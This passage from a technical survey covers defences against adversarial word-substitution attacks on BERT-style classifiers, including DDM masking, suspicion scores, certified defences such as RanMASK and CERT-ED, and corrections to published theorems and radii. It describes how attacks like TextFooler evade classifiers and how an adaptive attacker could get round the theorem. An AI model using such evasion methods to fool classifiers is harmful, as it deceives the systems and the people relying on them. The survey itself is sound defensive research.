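In unaltered texts, the discriminator tends to flag names, rare entities and connecting words. Zhu and colleagues regard this as an advantage over gradient scores, because such words seldom carry the core meaning. That is plausible for film reviews, where adjectives express most of the opinion. In news, a name can be the best clue to the topic, although the AG News results show no obvious harm. A fixed number of masks is a bigger problem for short texts, since five masks would remove most of a seven-word review. Zhu and colleagues did not test on the short-text datasets SST2 or MR. The discriminator must also match the language of the text.

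These detection rates for all four methods come from fixed-text tests, so the attacker never had to get past the detector.

### How many masks hit a substituted word

Yang and colleagues compared FGWS, WDR and MLMD inside DDM, with each method masking 20% of the tokens. RTD-Guard had not yet appeared. Because they knew which tokens the attacks had changed, they could count how many of those each method masked. *Recall* is the share of substituted tokens that received a mask. They did not report *precision*, the share of masks that fell on substituted tokens, but it follows from their counts:

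precision = masked substitutes / (masked substitutes + masked ordinary tokens)

On IMDB reviews attacked with TextFooler, 13,365 of FGWS's 42,999 masks (31.1%) fell on words the attacker had substituted. The other 29,634 fell on ordinary words.

| Dataset | Score | Recall | Precision | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | FGWS | 69.1 | 63.8 | 63.3 |
| | WDR | 71.9 | 66.4 | 66.7 |
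| | MLMD | 73.1 | 67.5 | 67.0 |
| AG News | FGWS | 91.8 | 81.2 | 82.3 |
| | WDR | 97.1 | 84.1 | 87.5 |
| | MLMD | 98.5 | 84.6 | 88.7 |
| IMDB | FGWS | 88.8 | 31.1 | 76.3 |
| | WDR | 94.4 | 33.0 | 84.5 |
| | MLMD | 94.7 | 33.1 | 86.5 |
| MR | FGWS | 63.1 | 53.6 | 55.2 |
| | WDR | 69.3 | 58.9 | 62.5 |
| | MLMD | 76.1 | 64.7 | 65.3 |

*DDM with three suspicion scores under TextFooler, in %. Precision calculated from the published counts.*

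Precision on IMDB is low mostly because of the budget. TextFooler changed about 7% of the tokens there, so a 20% budget provides nearly three masks for every substitute, and even a perfect scoring method could not get precision above 35%. Choosing tokens at random would give a precision of 7% and a recall of 20%, so FGWS is far better than chance.

On SST2 the attack changed about 18% of the tokens, almost as many as the budget covers, so nearly every mask on an ordinary word leaves a substitute in place. FGWS misses 31% of the substitutes. But the budget can't be the whole explanation, because the attack also changed about 18% of the tokens on AG News, where all three scores did much better. AG News texts are more than twice as long, which may make it easier to tell substitutes from the ordinary words that decide the label.

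The AG News comparison under TextFooler is flawed because the number of substituted tokens differs between methods. It should be the same if all three ran on the same texts, and in the other rows it nearly is, but here the totals are 7,780 for FGWS, 7,629 for WDR and 7,312 for MLMD. MLMD masked only about 60 more substitutes than FGWS (7,204 against 7,144). If MLMD's total had also been 7,780 and it had masked the same number, its recall would have been 92.6%, less than a percentage point above that of FGWS. The article's discussion of this case also gives F1 scores that disagree with its table. Against BERT-ATTACK, where the totals do match, recall on AG News was 93.6% for MLMD and 92.4% for FGWS.

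The counts for every dataset also add up to almost exactly 1,000 times the average text length, which suggests that Yang and colleagues scaled them to an average text instead of tallying them directly. If so, the percentages would still be roughly right.

Across the four datasets and four attacks, recall averaged 82.3% for FGWS, 84.1% for WDR and 86.8% for MLMD. FGWS does best when the attack misspells words, because misspellings are nearly always rare words. Against DeepWordBug on AG News, its recall of 95.3% was the highest of the three.

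Yang and colleagues conclude that higher recall leads to higher accuracy under attack, and that missing a substitute does more harm than masking an ordinary word. The results mostly fit. On IMDB, DDM with FGWS classifies 76.3% of attacked reviews correctly even though it masks more than two ordinary words for every substitute. But higher recall doesn't always bring higher accuracy. Against DeepWordBug on IMDB, WDR had slightly higher recall than FGWS (90.2% versus 89.1%) but lower accuracy (82.7% versus 84.2%). Their direct comparison of the two kinds of mistake is also weak. It relies on MLMD and WDR, which masked the same share of ordinary words on IMDB under TextFooler, but MLMD's recall was only 0.3 points higher, which hardly explains a two-point difference in accuracy.

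DDM uses FGWS by default, although it has the lowest average recall of the three. The advantage of FGWS is speed. Looking up the counts added 1.1 seconds to a classification time of 2.8 seconds on AG News.

### Combining the scores

Since the three scores depend on different assumptions, they might make different mistakes. Yang and colleagues converted each method's scores to a common scale, averaged the three values for each token, and masked the 20% of tokens with the highest averages.

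The combination beat FGWS in all 16 pairings of dataset and attack, but it added very little to MLMD alone. Average recall rose from 86.8% to 87.0%, and accuracy under attack was higher in 11 of the 16 pairings. On AG News under TextFooler, accuracy rose from 88.7% to 89.6%. On MR under TextFooler, accuracy fell from 65.3% to 61.1% and recall from 76.1% to 70.2%. FGWS and WDR were both much weaker than MLMD there, and a plain average gives them two thirds of the weight.

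WDR and MLMD also overlap, because both depend mainly on how the prediction changes when a word disappears. A discriminator like the one in RTD-Guard might add more independent information, but Yang and colleagues' combination did not include one. With the original settings of WDR and MLMD, the combination needs more than 170 extra runs of the classifier for a 43-word text. Nearly all of those runs go towards a gain over FGWS that MLMD provides on its own.

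## Replacing suspicious words with masks before classification

After every token has a suspicion score, DDM replaces the M highest-scoring tokens with [MASK] and classifies the masked text once. M follows the same formula as in training, and even a very short text gets at least one mask.

### One attacked sentence

Take the altered review "A moving heist film with wondrous acting" again, with the same invented word counts. An undefended classifier labels it negative.

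1. **Score.** DDM looks up how often each token occurs in the training texts.
2. **Rank.** The rarest tokens go to the top of the list, so the order begins "wondrous", "heist", "moving".
3. **Replace.** M is 2 for this review, so "wondrous" and "heist" become masks. The remaining words keep their positions. The masks have no position numbers, just as in training.
4. **Classify.** The model computes the [CLS] summary and returns the label with the highest score. With "wondrous" gone, that label may well be positive again.

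DDM with word counts never classifies the unmasked text, so unlike the detectors it can't detect attacks. It also masks unaltered texts, which seems to do little harm overall, since Yang and colleagues report clean accuracy within half a point of ordinary BERT on all four datasets.

Yang and colleagues' illustration of this step is a little misleading. An attacker has altered four words of a film review, changing "never" to "mever", "Lucille" to "play", "autobiography" to "autobigraphy" and "many" to "much". The defence masks three of them, along with the ordinary word "her", but leaves "autobigraphy" unmasked. Word counts could hardly produce that choice, because "her" and "much" are common and the misspelling is rare. In the 2024 preprint, Yang and colleagues also define the score as a token's frequency divided by the size of the training corpus. Taken literally, that would mask the most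 common words, but they make clear elsewhere that they mean the rarest.

### Masking, refilling and choosing at random

The 36 combinations described earlier also show how much each part of the inference step matters. In each cell of the table below, the first figure is for a model with ordinary fine-tuning and the second is for one trained with inserted masks.

| Treatment of the incoming text | SST2 | AG News | IMDB | MR |
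|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6 / 30.4 | 19.1 / 38.8 | 10.3 / 31.9 | 6.5 / 27.9 |
| Rare words masked (DDM) | 41.7 / 63.3 | 46.2 / 82.3 | 43.7 / 76.3 | 37.8 / 55.2 |
| Random words masked | 37.5 / 42.8 | 54.2 / 60.7 | 41.5 / 44.7 | 31.8 / 49.3 |
| Rare words refilled | 40.2 / 52.9 | 57.5 / 71.0 | 45.2 / 69.8 | 47.3 / 53.2 |
| Random words refilled | 36.4 / 41.7 | 49.7 / 61.0 | 41.2 / 44.2 | 39.5 / 50.4 |
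| Masks inserted, all words kept | 38.9 / 50.9 | 44.7 / 69.8 | 42.3 / 57.9 | 39.7 / 50.8 |

*Accuracy under TextFooler, in %.*

For the model trained with inserted masks, masking rare words works best on every dataset. Across the four attacks, it beats masking random words by an average of 20 points and refilling rare words by an average of 7. Inserting masks while keeping every word does better in only one of the 16 dataset-attack pairs (DeepWordBug on IMDB, 87.7% against 84.2%).

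Yang and colleagues attribute refilling's poor results to the language model's wrong guesses, which can mislead the classifier. *Double Trouble* (2021) provides independent evidence that such guesses are often wrong. In its tests, BERT's top guess for a single missing word matched the original about 49% of the time on film-review sentences, and 60% to 65% on two other datasets with longer texts. DDM's refilling variant has a harder task, because it must fill in a fifth of the text using surrounding words that may still contain substitutes.

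But wrong guesses can't be the whole explanation. With ordinary fine-tuning, refilling rare words does better than masking them in 8 of the 16 pairings, including all four on AG News, where it leads by 11 to 19 points. Masking pulls ahead only after the model has trained with masks. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives a reason to expect this. Suppose a developer fine-tunes BERT to label single words as positive or negative and then gives it a lone [MASK]. The fine-tuning data doesn't determine the answer, so the answer depends largely on accidents such as the random starting weights. A real word, even the wrong one, is at least the kind of input the classifier was trained on.

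Hase and colleagues propose also training on a copy of each text with between 50% and 95% of its tokens removed. This made their models much more robust to missing words and lowered clean accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets. DDM, by contrast, does not remove words during training.

With ordinary fine-tuning, masking random words raises accuracy on SST2 from 4.6% to 37.5%, although a random choice covers only about a fifth of the attacker's substitutes. Inserting masks at the front, which removes no words, raises it to 38.9%. On AG News, masking random words works better than masking the rare ones. So a good part of the gain comes from disturbing the text in almost any way, and the rest from removing the attacker's words.

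A plausible explanation from Zhu and colleagues is that attacked texts lie just across the boundary between two labels, so a small further change of any kind can push them back. If so, masking would help most against texts prepared for another model. An attacker who searches for substitutions with the defence in place keeps going until the masked text is misclassified too (see "What the reported tests show and how far they can be compared").

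### How many words to mask

Yang and colleagues varied the mask budget from 10% to 50% in steps of five points. Accuracy under attack was good between 15% and 30% and usually peaked near 20%, though in some cases on AG News and IMDB the best budget was 25% or 30%. Accuracy declined above 30%, probably because the masks removed too much of the meaning.

On SST2, masking 10% of the words would leave almost half of the substitutes in the text, even if the score ranked every substitute first. On IMDB, where the attack changes fewer words, masking less than 10% would be enough with such a score. The best percentage for IMDB is higher in practice because scoring by word counts ranks many ordinary words above the substitutes, and a long review can spare those words.

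Accuracy declines slowly at high budgets, so the exact budget matters little. Judging by the range of the published plot, accuracy on AG News stayed at roughly 74% or more even when half of the tokens were masks, evidently because a news item contains many clues to its topic.

A drawback of a fixed budget is that it treats attacked and unaltered texts alike. Yang and colleagues suggest masking tokens until their suspicion scores add up to a chosen total, so that the number of masks would depend on how suspicion is spread over the text, but they leave this to future work.

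### Other blank symbols

Yang and colleagues repeated their experiments with [PAD] and with [UNK], the token for a word outside the vocabulary. The [PAD] scores quoted earlier come from those runs.

| Symbol | SST2 | AG News | IMDB | MR | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [MASK] | 69.1 | 83.8 | 80.5 | 62.5 | 73.9 |
| [PAD] | 68.2 | 85.2 | 78.4 | 60.2 | 73.0 |
| [UNK] | 63.5 | 83.5 | 76.5 | 59.5 | 70.7 |

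*Accuracy under attack, in %, averaged over four attacks. Calculated from the published scores.*

[MASK] performs slightly better on average, but [PAD] performs best in 4 of the 16 pairings and [UNK] in 3. This fits the earlier suggestion that the classifier learns to ignore whichever symbol is used.

Zhu and colleagues found much the same with RTD-Guard, whose classifier was not trained on text with blanks. At a 10% false-alarm rate on AG News, RTD-Guard caught 97.8% of TextFooler attacks when it replaced words with [UNK] and 97.5% when it used [MASK]. Against BAE, [MASK] did better, catching 98.1% of attacks compared with 95.7% for [UNK].

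A placeholder may still be better than deleting the word, since deletion shifts the later words forward. *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* (2022) illustrates this with one sentence, in which the attention weight from "metric" to "amazing" was 0.07. Deleting the word "is" raised the weight to 0.12, while replacing it with [UNK] raised it only to 0.08. The grid has no deletion variant, so it is unknown whether this matters for DDM. The [PAD] results may come close to one. Software for BERT normally makes the attention step skip [PAD], and if Yang and colleagues left that setting on, which they don't specify, their [PAD] version removed the word but kept its place empty.

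### Leaving some suspicious words in

One variant of DDM randomly replaces each flagged token with a mask (60% chance), inserts a mask before it (30%), or leaves it unchanged (10%). The idea comes from the 80/10/10 split in BERT's pretraining, and the variant changes only inference.

It improved accuracy under attack in almost every case. The average over four attacks rose from 69.1% to 71.4% on SST2 and from 80.5% to 82.3% on IMDB. These gains are modest, but any gain is unexpected, because masking only some of the flagged words leaves more of the attacker's words in the text. On SST2 under TextFooler, word counts flag 69% of the substitutes, so if only 60% of those are masked, the defence removes about 41% of the attacker's words.

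Yang and colleagues attribute this result to the ordinary words that the variant keeps. That explanation is hard to reconcile with their earlier conclusion that missing a substitute does more harm than masking an ordinary word. The result fits better with the fragility of attacked texts. The extra masks may also contribute, since inserting masks helps even when no words are removed.

### What it costs to run

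When DDM uses word counts as the score, it runs the classifier once per text, the same as with no defence, but it also takes time to score the tokens.

| Dataset | Undefended | DDM: classifying | DDM: scoring | DDM: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 1.70 |
| AG News | 2.82 | 2.76 | 1.12 | 3.88 |
| IMDB | 5.81 | 5.86 | 4.95 | 10.81 |
| MR | 1.11 | 1.06 | 0.56 | 1.62 |

*Inference time in seconds. Totals calculated from the published times.*

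Yang and colleagues call the additional time minimal, but the averages they compare (2.63 and 2.65 seconds) leave out the scoring. With scoring included, inference takes 38% longer on AG News and nearly twice as long on SST2 and IMDB. That is still little extra time for a defence, and looking up the counts faster could probably reduce it.

Better scores take longer to compute. In tests by Zhu and colleagues on 2,444 news items, ELECTRA's discriminator, which RTD-Guard uses to find suspicious words, took 17.5 seconds, compared with 8.9 seconds for the classifier. DDM would take about three times as long as an undefended model with that discriminator's scores, and a little over twice as long with the smallest discriminator, which took 11.0 seconds.

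Yang and colleagues also report that masking reduces the number of arithmetic operations on AG News from 7.01 to 4.21 billion, which they explain by saying that masked tokens bypass part of the computation. But in a standard BERT, a mask goes through the same twelve layers as any other token, and replacing a word doesn't shorten the text. The 40% saving also doesn't show up in the classification times, which barely change.

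### The geometric argument

Yang and colleagues support these experiments with a theorem. Like the argument for MI4D, it starts from the fact that an attention step produces weighted averages. It involves four points:

- **a** is the original word.
- **r** is the attacker's replacement.
- **m** is [MASK].
- **s** is the context, meaning all the unchanged words combined.

For a single attention step, the unchanged words can be combined into one point, s, because a weighted average can be computed in two stages, first over the unchanged words and then over s and the remaining word. The [CLS] vector of the original text therefore lies on the line from s to a. After the attack, it lies on the line from s to r. After DDM masks the substitute, it lies on the line from s to m. If the defence inserts a mask and keeps the substitute, as MI4D does, the vector lies in the triangle with corners s, m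 and r. When an attacker changes several words, a and r each stand for a combination of words.

The attention weights determine where on the line the [CLS] vector falls, and they are hard to predict. Yang and colleagues assume that the vector is uniformly distributed on the line or in the triangle (the convex hull of the points).

Lemma 1 gives the average squared distance between two such vectors. With s at the origin, the vector for the original text is αa and the vector for another text is βb, where b is whichever point has taken the place of a. The fractions α and β are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Expanding the square gives

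E‖αa − βb‖² = E(α²)‖a‖² + E(β²)‖b‖² − 2E(α)E(β) a·b

The average of α² is 1/3 and the average of α is 1/2, so

E‖αa − βb‖² = ⅓‖a‖² + ⅓‖b‖² − ½ a·b

Lemma 2 is a similar formula for a vector in a triangle. Theorem 1 uses both lemmas to rank the defences by how close, on average, they bring the [CLS] vector to that of the original text. Masking the substitute is best, inserting a mask and keeping the substitute comes next, and doing nothing is worst.

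The ranking holds only under a condition. The substitute r must lie far enough from the context s, beyond the largest of three minimum distances. The simplest of them is

‖r‖ ≥ ‖m‖ / cos(m, r)

where the lengths are distances from s and the cosine, which must be positive, measures how nearly m and r lie in the same direction. The other two also depend on a.

### Putting numbers into the theorem

This condition sets a minimum distance from the context for the substitute r, which the attacker chooses. A cosine is never more than 1, so the substitute must be at least as far from the context as the mask is. If the two are equally far away, the condition fails unless they are the same point. Yang and colleagues nonetheless call the condition "relatively mild" and interpret it as meaning that the words are centred around the context.

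An example in two dimensions shows what happens when the condition fails. Put s at the origin and let a = r = (1, 0), so that the classifier sees no difference between the original word and its synonym. Let m = (0.6, 0.8), which is just as far from s. Lemma 1 gives

- after masking: ⅓ + ⅓ − ½ × 0.6 = 0.37
- with the synonym left alone: ⅓ + ⅓ − ½ × 1 = 0.17

Masking moves the representation further from the original here. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because r has length 1 and the condition requires at least 2.08. If the model represents a synonym identically to the original word, the substitution won't change the label, so an attacker would keep searching. But the same calculation applies whenever DDM masks an ordinary word, and most of its masks on IMDB fall on ordinary words. Masking can also increase the distance when r differs from a. With r = (0.8, 0.6), the distance is 0.27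 without masking and 0.37 with it.

TextFooler accepts only substitutes that are close to the original word in a word-vector space other than the classifier's own. An attacker who knows the theorem could look for words that flip the label and are also close to the original in the classifier's space. The theorem offers no protection against these substitutes.

The figure of 0.17 also shows a problem with the assumption. If a and r are identical, the two texts are identical to the model and the true distance is zero, but Lemma 1 gives a positive distance because it draws α and β independently, as if the model's attention to the same word changed each time. If both texts had the same fraction α, the average squared distance would be ⅓‖a − b‖². Masking would then help exactly when the mask is closer to the original word than the substitute is, and a good synonym is chosen to be close.

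Uniformly distributed fractions are also unrealistic because they average one half. The altered words would typically receive half of all the attention, even though they make up about 7% of an IMDB review.

### An error in Lemma 2

Lemma 2 concerns a vector spread uniformly over the triangle with corners s, b and c. The proof constructs this vector by picking a random point on the side between b and c, then moving it towards s, to a uniformly random fraction of its original distance from s. The result isn't uniform, because half of the points end up less than halfway from s to the opposite side, in a region with only a quarter of the triangle's area. With s at the origin, the average of these points is (b + c)/4, whereas the average over a uniform triangle is (b + c)/3.

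For a truly uniform distribution, the average squared distance from αa is

⅓‖a‖² + ⅙‖b‖² + ⅙‖c‖² + ⅙ b·c − ⅓ a·b − ⅓ a·c

The correction can change the ranking. Let a = (1, 0), m = (0, 1) and r = (0.5, 1.5). The substitute r has length 1.58, which exceeds the 1.42 required by the condition, so the theorem applies.

| Defence | Lemma 2 as published | Uniform triangle |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute masked | 0.67 | 0.67 |
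| Mask inserted, substitute kept | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Nothing done | 0.92 | 0.92 |

*Average squared distance from the original [CLS] vector.*

With a uniform triangle, inserting a mask is worse than doing nothing, which contradicts the theorem. The comparison between masking the substitute and doing nothing still holds, because it relies only on Lemma 1.

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same geometric picture. Hu and colleagues compared volumes and concluded that inserting masks must be at least as good as replacing words with them, while Yang and colleagues compared distances and concluded that replacing the attacker's substitutes is better. The geometry alone doesn't settle the matter, but the experiments favour replacement when the defence can find the substitutes.

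### From one attention step to a label

The picture of lines and triangles describes a single attention step, which is only part of what BERT does. As Meng and colleagues explain, each layer runs several attention steps in parallel, joins their results and passes them through a further network that doesn't compute an average. After the first layer, the representations of the unchanged words also contain information from the substitute or the mask, so s is no longer the same point in the original, attacked and masked texts.

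Meng and colleagues found that RoBERTa reserves some dimensions for the mask, especially in the deeper layers, which may also make the mask a poor point to move towards. In Lemma 1, any part of m in those dimensions adds to ‖m‖² but not to a·m, so it increases the distance after masking. Training with inserted masks might reduce this effect, but nobody has measured whether it does.

Even a correct theorem about distances would not guarantee a correct label. Suppose a classifier answers "positive" whenever the first coordinate of the [CLS] vector is above 0.5, and the original text is at (0.6, 0). An attack moves it to (0.3, 0), and masking moves it back to (0.45, 0). Masking has halved the distance to the original, but the label is still negative. A vector at (0.6, 0.9) would get the right label despite being three times as far from the original as the attacked one. The theorem also concerns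 averages, so it guarantees nothing about any particular text. Proving that a label can't change requires a different method (see "Random masking with voting, and what it can prove").

Yang and colleagues acknowledge part of this in their conclusion, where they write that the assumption of uniformity may not hold, especially for complex attacks. They call for work on other distributions and a full geometric analysis of BERT's layers. They don't report a more direct check, which would be to compute the [CLS] vectors of their original, attacked and masked texts and measure how often masking brings the attacked text's vector closer to the original's.

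## Random masking with voting, and what it can prove

Random masking with voting can prove that an attacker who changes only a few words can't change the label given to a particular text. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, introduced RanMASK, which masks words at random instead of looking for suspicious ones. The defender can therefore calculate how often an attacker's words stay visible, wherever the attacker puts them.

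### Many copies and one vote

During training, the developer masks a fixed share of the words in each text, chosen at random each time, and fine-tunes BERT or RoBERTa on the masked texts with their original labels. The share is 90% for AG News, so the classifier learns to recognise a topic from about four words out of forty.

In use, RanMASK works as follows:

1. It picks k of the text's h words at random, keeps those and masks the rest.
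2. The classifier labels this masked copy.
3. The first two steps repeat with new random choices, 1,000 times in the main experiments and 100 times in tests against attacks.
4. The label with the most votes becomes the answer.

Suppose an attacker changes five words of a 40-word text and each masked copy keeps four words. About 57% of the copies then contain none of the changed words, and 36% contain just one. Zeng and colleagues argue that a few of the changed words are often not enough to fool the classifier, because the attacker chose the full set to work together.

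When TextFooler attacked the defended model directly, accuracy on AG News was 55.1%, compared with 15.8% for an undefended RoBERTa. Averaging the copies' scores instead of counting votes gave 42.7%. Voting does better partly because it hinders the attacker's search ("Attackers who know the defence"), but the proof below doesn't depend on this effect.

### The certificate

Take a text of h words and a version in which an attacker has replaced d of them. Now compare two copies, one of each text, that keep the same k positions. If none of the d changed words is among those k, the copies are identical and get the same vote. There are C(h, k) ways to choose k positions from h, and C(h − d, k) of them avoid every changed word. The chance that a copy shows none of the changes is therefore

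C(h − d, k) / C(h, k)

Let Δ be 1 minus this chance, which is the share of copies the attacker can influence. In the worst case, all of those copies voted for the winning label before the attack and none does afterwards. If the label had a share p of the votes on the original text, it still has at least p − Δ on the altered one. So the label can't change if

p − Δ > 0.5

The largest d for which this holds is the text's certified radius.

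For h = 40, k = 4 and d = 2, the chance that a copy shows neither change is (36 × 35) / (40 × 39), or 0.81. Δ is then 0.19, and the label needs more than 69% of the votes.

| Changed words (d) | Copies showing none of them | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | more than 60% |
| 2 | 81% | more than 69% |
| 3 | 72% | more than 78% |
| 4 | 64% | more than 86% |
| 5 | 57% | more than 93% |
| 6 | 51% | more than 99% |
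| 7 | 45% | impossible |

*A 40-word text with four words kept in each copy.*

If each copy keeps 20 words instead of four, a changed word appears in half the copies. The label would then need more than 100% of the votes, so the method can't certify even one change. This is why certificates need masking rates near 90%.

Longer texts don't raise the limit much. In a long text, the chance that a copy hides all d changes is close to the masking rate raised to the power d, and that chance has to stay above one half. The radius therefore can't exceed 6 at a masking rate of 90%, or about 13 at 95%, whether the text has 100 words or 1,000.

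The guarantee is harder to get for very short texts. Suppose each copy of "A touching film with wonderful acting" keeps one word. Changing two words leaves four of the six possible copies untouched, so the label needs more than five-sixths of the votes. The classifier would therefore have to call all six copies positive, including those that show only "A" or "with".

### The factor beta

Zeng and colleagues use a slightly weaker condition:

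p − βΔ > 0.5

Here β is the share of the affected copies that voted for the winning label on the original text. The winning label can't lose copies that already voted for another label, so its loss is at most βΔ. Setting β to 1 gives the condition above.

The exact value of β depends on which words the attacker changes. Zeng and colleagues estimated it for randomly chosen positions, found that it was almost equal to p, and used p instead. For five changed words in the example, using p lowers the required vote from 93% to 87%, but the limit stays at six words.

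However, attackers don't choose positions at random. They pick the words that matter most, and copies showing those words are especially likely to have voted for the correct label. For example, suppose a 40-word review has eleven words of praise, and the classifier votes "positive" whenever it sees at least one of them and no insult. If each copy keeps four words, 74% of the copies vote "positive". Using p for β gives a certified radius of 3, but an attacker who replaces three of the words of praise with insults reduces the positive vote to 46%, which flips the label. Using β = 1 gives a radius of 2, which is correct. So the certificate is a proof only with β = 1, or with another value that is valid for every choice of positions.

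### Estimating the vote

The proof uses p, the share of votes over all possible copies. A 40-word text with four words kept has 91,390 possible copies, and a long review has far too many to try. Zeng and colleagues therefore classify 5,000 random copies and calculate a lower limit for p with 95% confidence, using a standard statistical method (the Clopper-Pearson bound). If 4,500 of the 5,000 copies vote for a label, the limit is about 89.3%, and this figure goes into the condition.

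Certifying a large radius takes many copies. Even if 100 copies all agree, the lower limit is only 97%, which is too low for the six-word row of the table. If 5,000 copies all agree, the limit is 99.9%. Each certificate also has up to a 5% chance of resting on an unluckily high count, so the guarantee is statistical even when the rest of the proof is sound.

### How many words RanMASK certifies

Zeng and colleagues report the median radius, the largest number of changed words for which they could certify at least half of the test texts. Texts the model gets wrong count as failures.

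| Dataset | Words masked | Clean accuracy | Published median radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 50% | 95.7 | 1 |
| | 80% | 92.0 | 3 |
| | 90% | 91.1 | 5 |
| | 95% | 85.8 | 5 |
| SST2 | 30% | 92.4 | 1 |
| | 70% | 83.3 | 2 |
| | 80% | 81.4 | 2 |
| | 90% | 49.6 | none |

*RanMASK with RoBERTa. Accuracy in %.*

The main result is that more than half of AG News texts keep their label no matter which five words an attacker changes, and more than half of SST2 texts keep theirs no matter which two words are changed. The SST2 result requires a model that misclassifies about one in six unaltered sentences. Training on SST2 failed at a masking rate of 90% because too few masked copies contained a word that expressed an opinion.

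The published radii are probably one too high. At a masking rate of 30%, a single changed word is visible in 70% of the copies, so no text can have a radius above 0, but the published median is 1. The difference arises because the printed algorithm raises d until the condition fails, then returns the d that failed instead of the last one that passed. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) reran RanMASK on AG News and found median radii of 2, 4 and 4 at masking rates of 80%, 90% and 95%, each one below the published figure. The corrected results would be four words for AG News and one for SST2.

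Even the published radii cover fewer word changes than a typical TextFooler attack makes, which is roughly seven words in forty on AG News and about 13 in an IMDB review. Huang and colleagues found a median radius of 2 for RanMASK on IMDB. RanMASK's proofs therefore don't cover most of its measured success against TextFooler.

On SST2, the version with the best results against attacks has no certificate. Zeng and colleagues masked only 30% of the words and were more likely to mask those to which a language model gave a low probability. This raised accuracy under TextFooler from 12.9% to 23.4%. The certificate is lost because its proof requires every set of positions to be equally likely, and in this version the attacker's words influence which positions the defence masks.

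### The price of voting

Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues compared RanMASK with several other defences in *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023). On AG News, RanMASK reduced RoBERTa's clean accuracy from 95.1% to 90.4%, and BERT's by a similar amount. Huang and colleagues measured a smaller loss of 2.4 points at a masking rate of 90%.

RanMASK slightly improved clean accuracy on IMDB, both in the original study and in tests by Hoang and colleagues. But the original study masked only 30% of the words on IMDB, which is too few for any certificate. When Huang and colleagues masked 90%, accuracy fell from 93.5% to 86.9%, and at 95% it was 50.0%, the same as random guessing.

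The added computation is a bigger drawback. BERT took 75 seconds to classify the IMDB test set without a defence and 1,752 seconds with RanMASK, about 23 times as long. DDM with word counts only about doubled the time. Calculating a certificate takes longer still, because it needs thousands of masked copies of each text. Huang and colleagues needed 13.3 seconds per IMDB review on an A100, a powerful data-centre processor.

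### Deleting words instead of masking them

RanMASK's certificate covers only replaced words. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that it can't cover deletions. They suggest handling an inserted word by adding a blank to the original text at the same place, but the certificate would then apply to the text with the blank, which may get different votes from the original.

Later methods keep the vote but treat the words differently. MaskPure refills the masks (see "Masking by gradient, and masking then refilling"), while CERT-ED deletes words and closes the gaps. CERT-ED deletes each word independently with a fixed probability q, typically 90%. If it deletes every word the attacker inserted or substituted from the altered text, and every word the attacker deleted or replaced from the original, the remaining text is the same in both. CERT-ED can therefore certify a prediction against any mixture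 of insertions, deletions and replacements, up to r edits in total.

The condition again depends on how many copies the attacker can influence. With r replaced words, a copy hides all of them with probability qʳ. Each remaining copy could move a vote from the winning label to the runner-up, which reduces the winner's lead by two votes. The label is safe if

2(1 − qʳ) < the winner's lead over the runner-up

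For q = 0.9 and r = 5, the lead must exceed 82 percentage points, for example 92% against 8%. Huang and colleagues prove that replacements are the worst kind of edit for the defender, so the same radius also covers the other kinds of edit. They assume nothing about how the affected copies vote, which avoids the problem with β.

They compared both methods on five datasets, including emails from a spam collection, unreliable news (LUN) and satirical news (SatNews).

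| Dataset | Average words | Undefended accuracy | RanMASK: accuracy, radius | CERT-ED: accuracy, radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 | 94.8 | 92.4, 4 | 91.7, 3 |
| IMDB | 231 | 93.5 | 86.9, 2 | 88.3, 2 |
| Spam emails | 228 | 98.0 | 97.7, 6 | 97.8, 6 |
| LUN | 270 | 99.2 | 97.9, 6 | 98.3, 6 |
| SatNews | 385 | 94.2 | 92.1, 4 | 93.2, 5 |

*Clean accuracy in % and median certified radius in words, with 90% of words masked or deleted.*

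CERT-ED's radius also covers insertions and deletions, so it gives broader protection than an equal radius from the other method. At a rate of 90%, the radius can't exceed six, and both methods reach that limit on spam and LUN. Deleting 95% of the words raised CERT-ED's median radius to 10 on both datasets, with accuracy of 97.8% on spam and 96.1% on LUN. At 99%, the median for spam was 25, but accuracy dropped to 84.2%.

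The radius depends more on the kind of task than on the length of the text. IMDB reviews are as long as the emails, but their median radius is only a third as large. Almost any handful of words from a spam email is enough to identify it as spam, while the opinion in a review may depend on a few adjectives.

Deletion also makes the copies shorter, which saves time. A certificate for an IMDB review took 3.3 seconds, a quarter of RanMASK's time.

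Huang and colleagues also examined Text-CRS, an earlier method with separate certificates for insertions and deletions. These certificates hold only if the total distance that words move stays within a limit. Deleting the first word of a text moves all the others, which exceeds the limit, so Text-CRS certifies no arbitrary insertions or deletions for any text longer than two words.

### Search rankings and synonym lists

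*RobustMask* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies random masking to search engines, where an attacker edits a document to raise its ranking. It scores many masked copies of each document and averages the scores. The certificate is meant to show that changing up to R words in a document outside the top K cannot move it into the top K. This requires the score of the document in position K to exceed the next one's by more than R changed words could add.

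They report certificates for more than 20% of top-10 candidates against changes to up to 30% of the text. These figures lack a valid proof. The printed theorem multiplies the possible gain by 1/C(T, k), the chance of drawing one particular set of k kept words from a document of T words, but the calculation already includes that chance. For a 58-word passage with six words kept, the error makes the bound about 40 million times too small.

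Without the extra factor, and with β at its safe value of 1, changing 17 of the 58 words could raise the score by up to 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1. Neighbouring search results would rarely differ by that much. The defence still helped against real attacks. On one set of test queries, a word-substitution attack called PRADA succeeded 78.6% of the time against an undefended BERT ranker and 23.8% of the time when 90% of the words were masked.

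A certificate can also do without masks and votes. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, work with two older types of network, LSTMs and CNNs. They calculate upper limits on how strongly each output reacts to a change in the input numbers (M) and on how quickly that reaction itself can change (T). If an attack moves the j-th input number by δ_j, then output i moves by at most

Σ M_ij |δ_j| + ½ Σ T_ijk |δ_j| |δ_k|

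where the first sum runs over all input numbers and the second over all pairs of them. Training adds a penalty that keeps both limits small. If the outputs can't move far enough to change their order, the label is safe.

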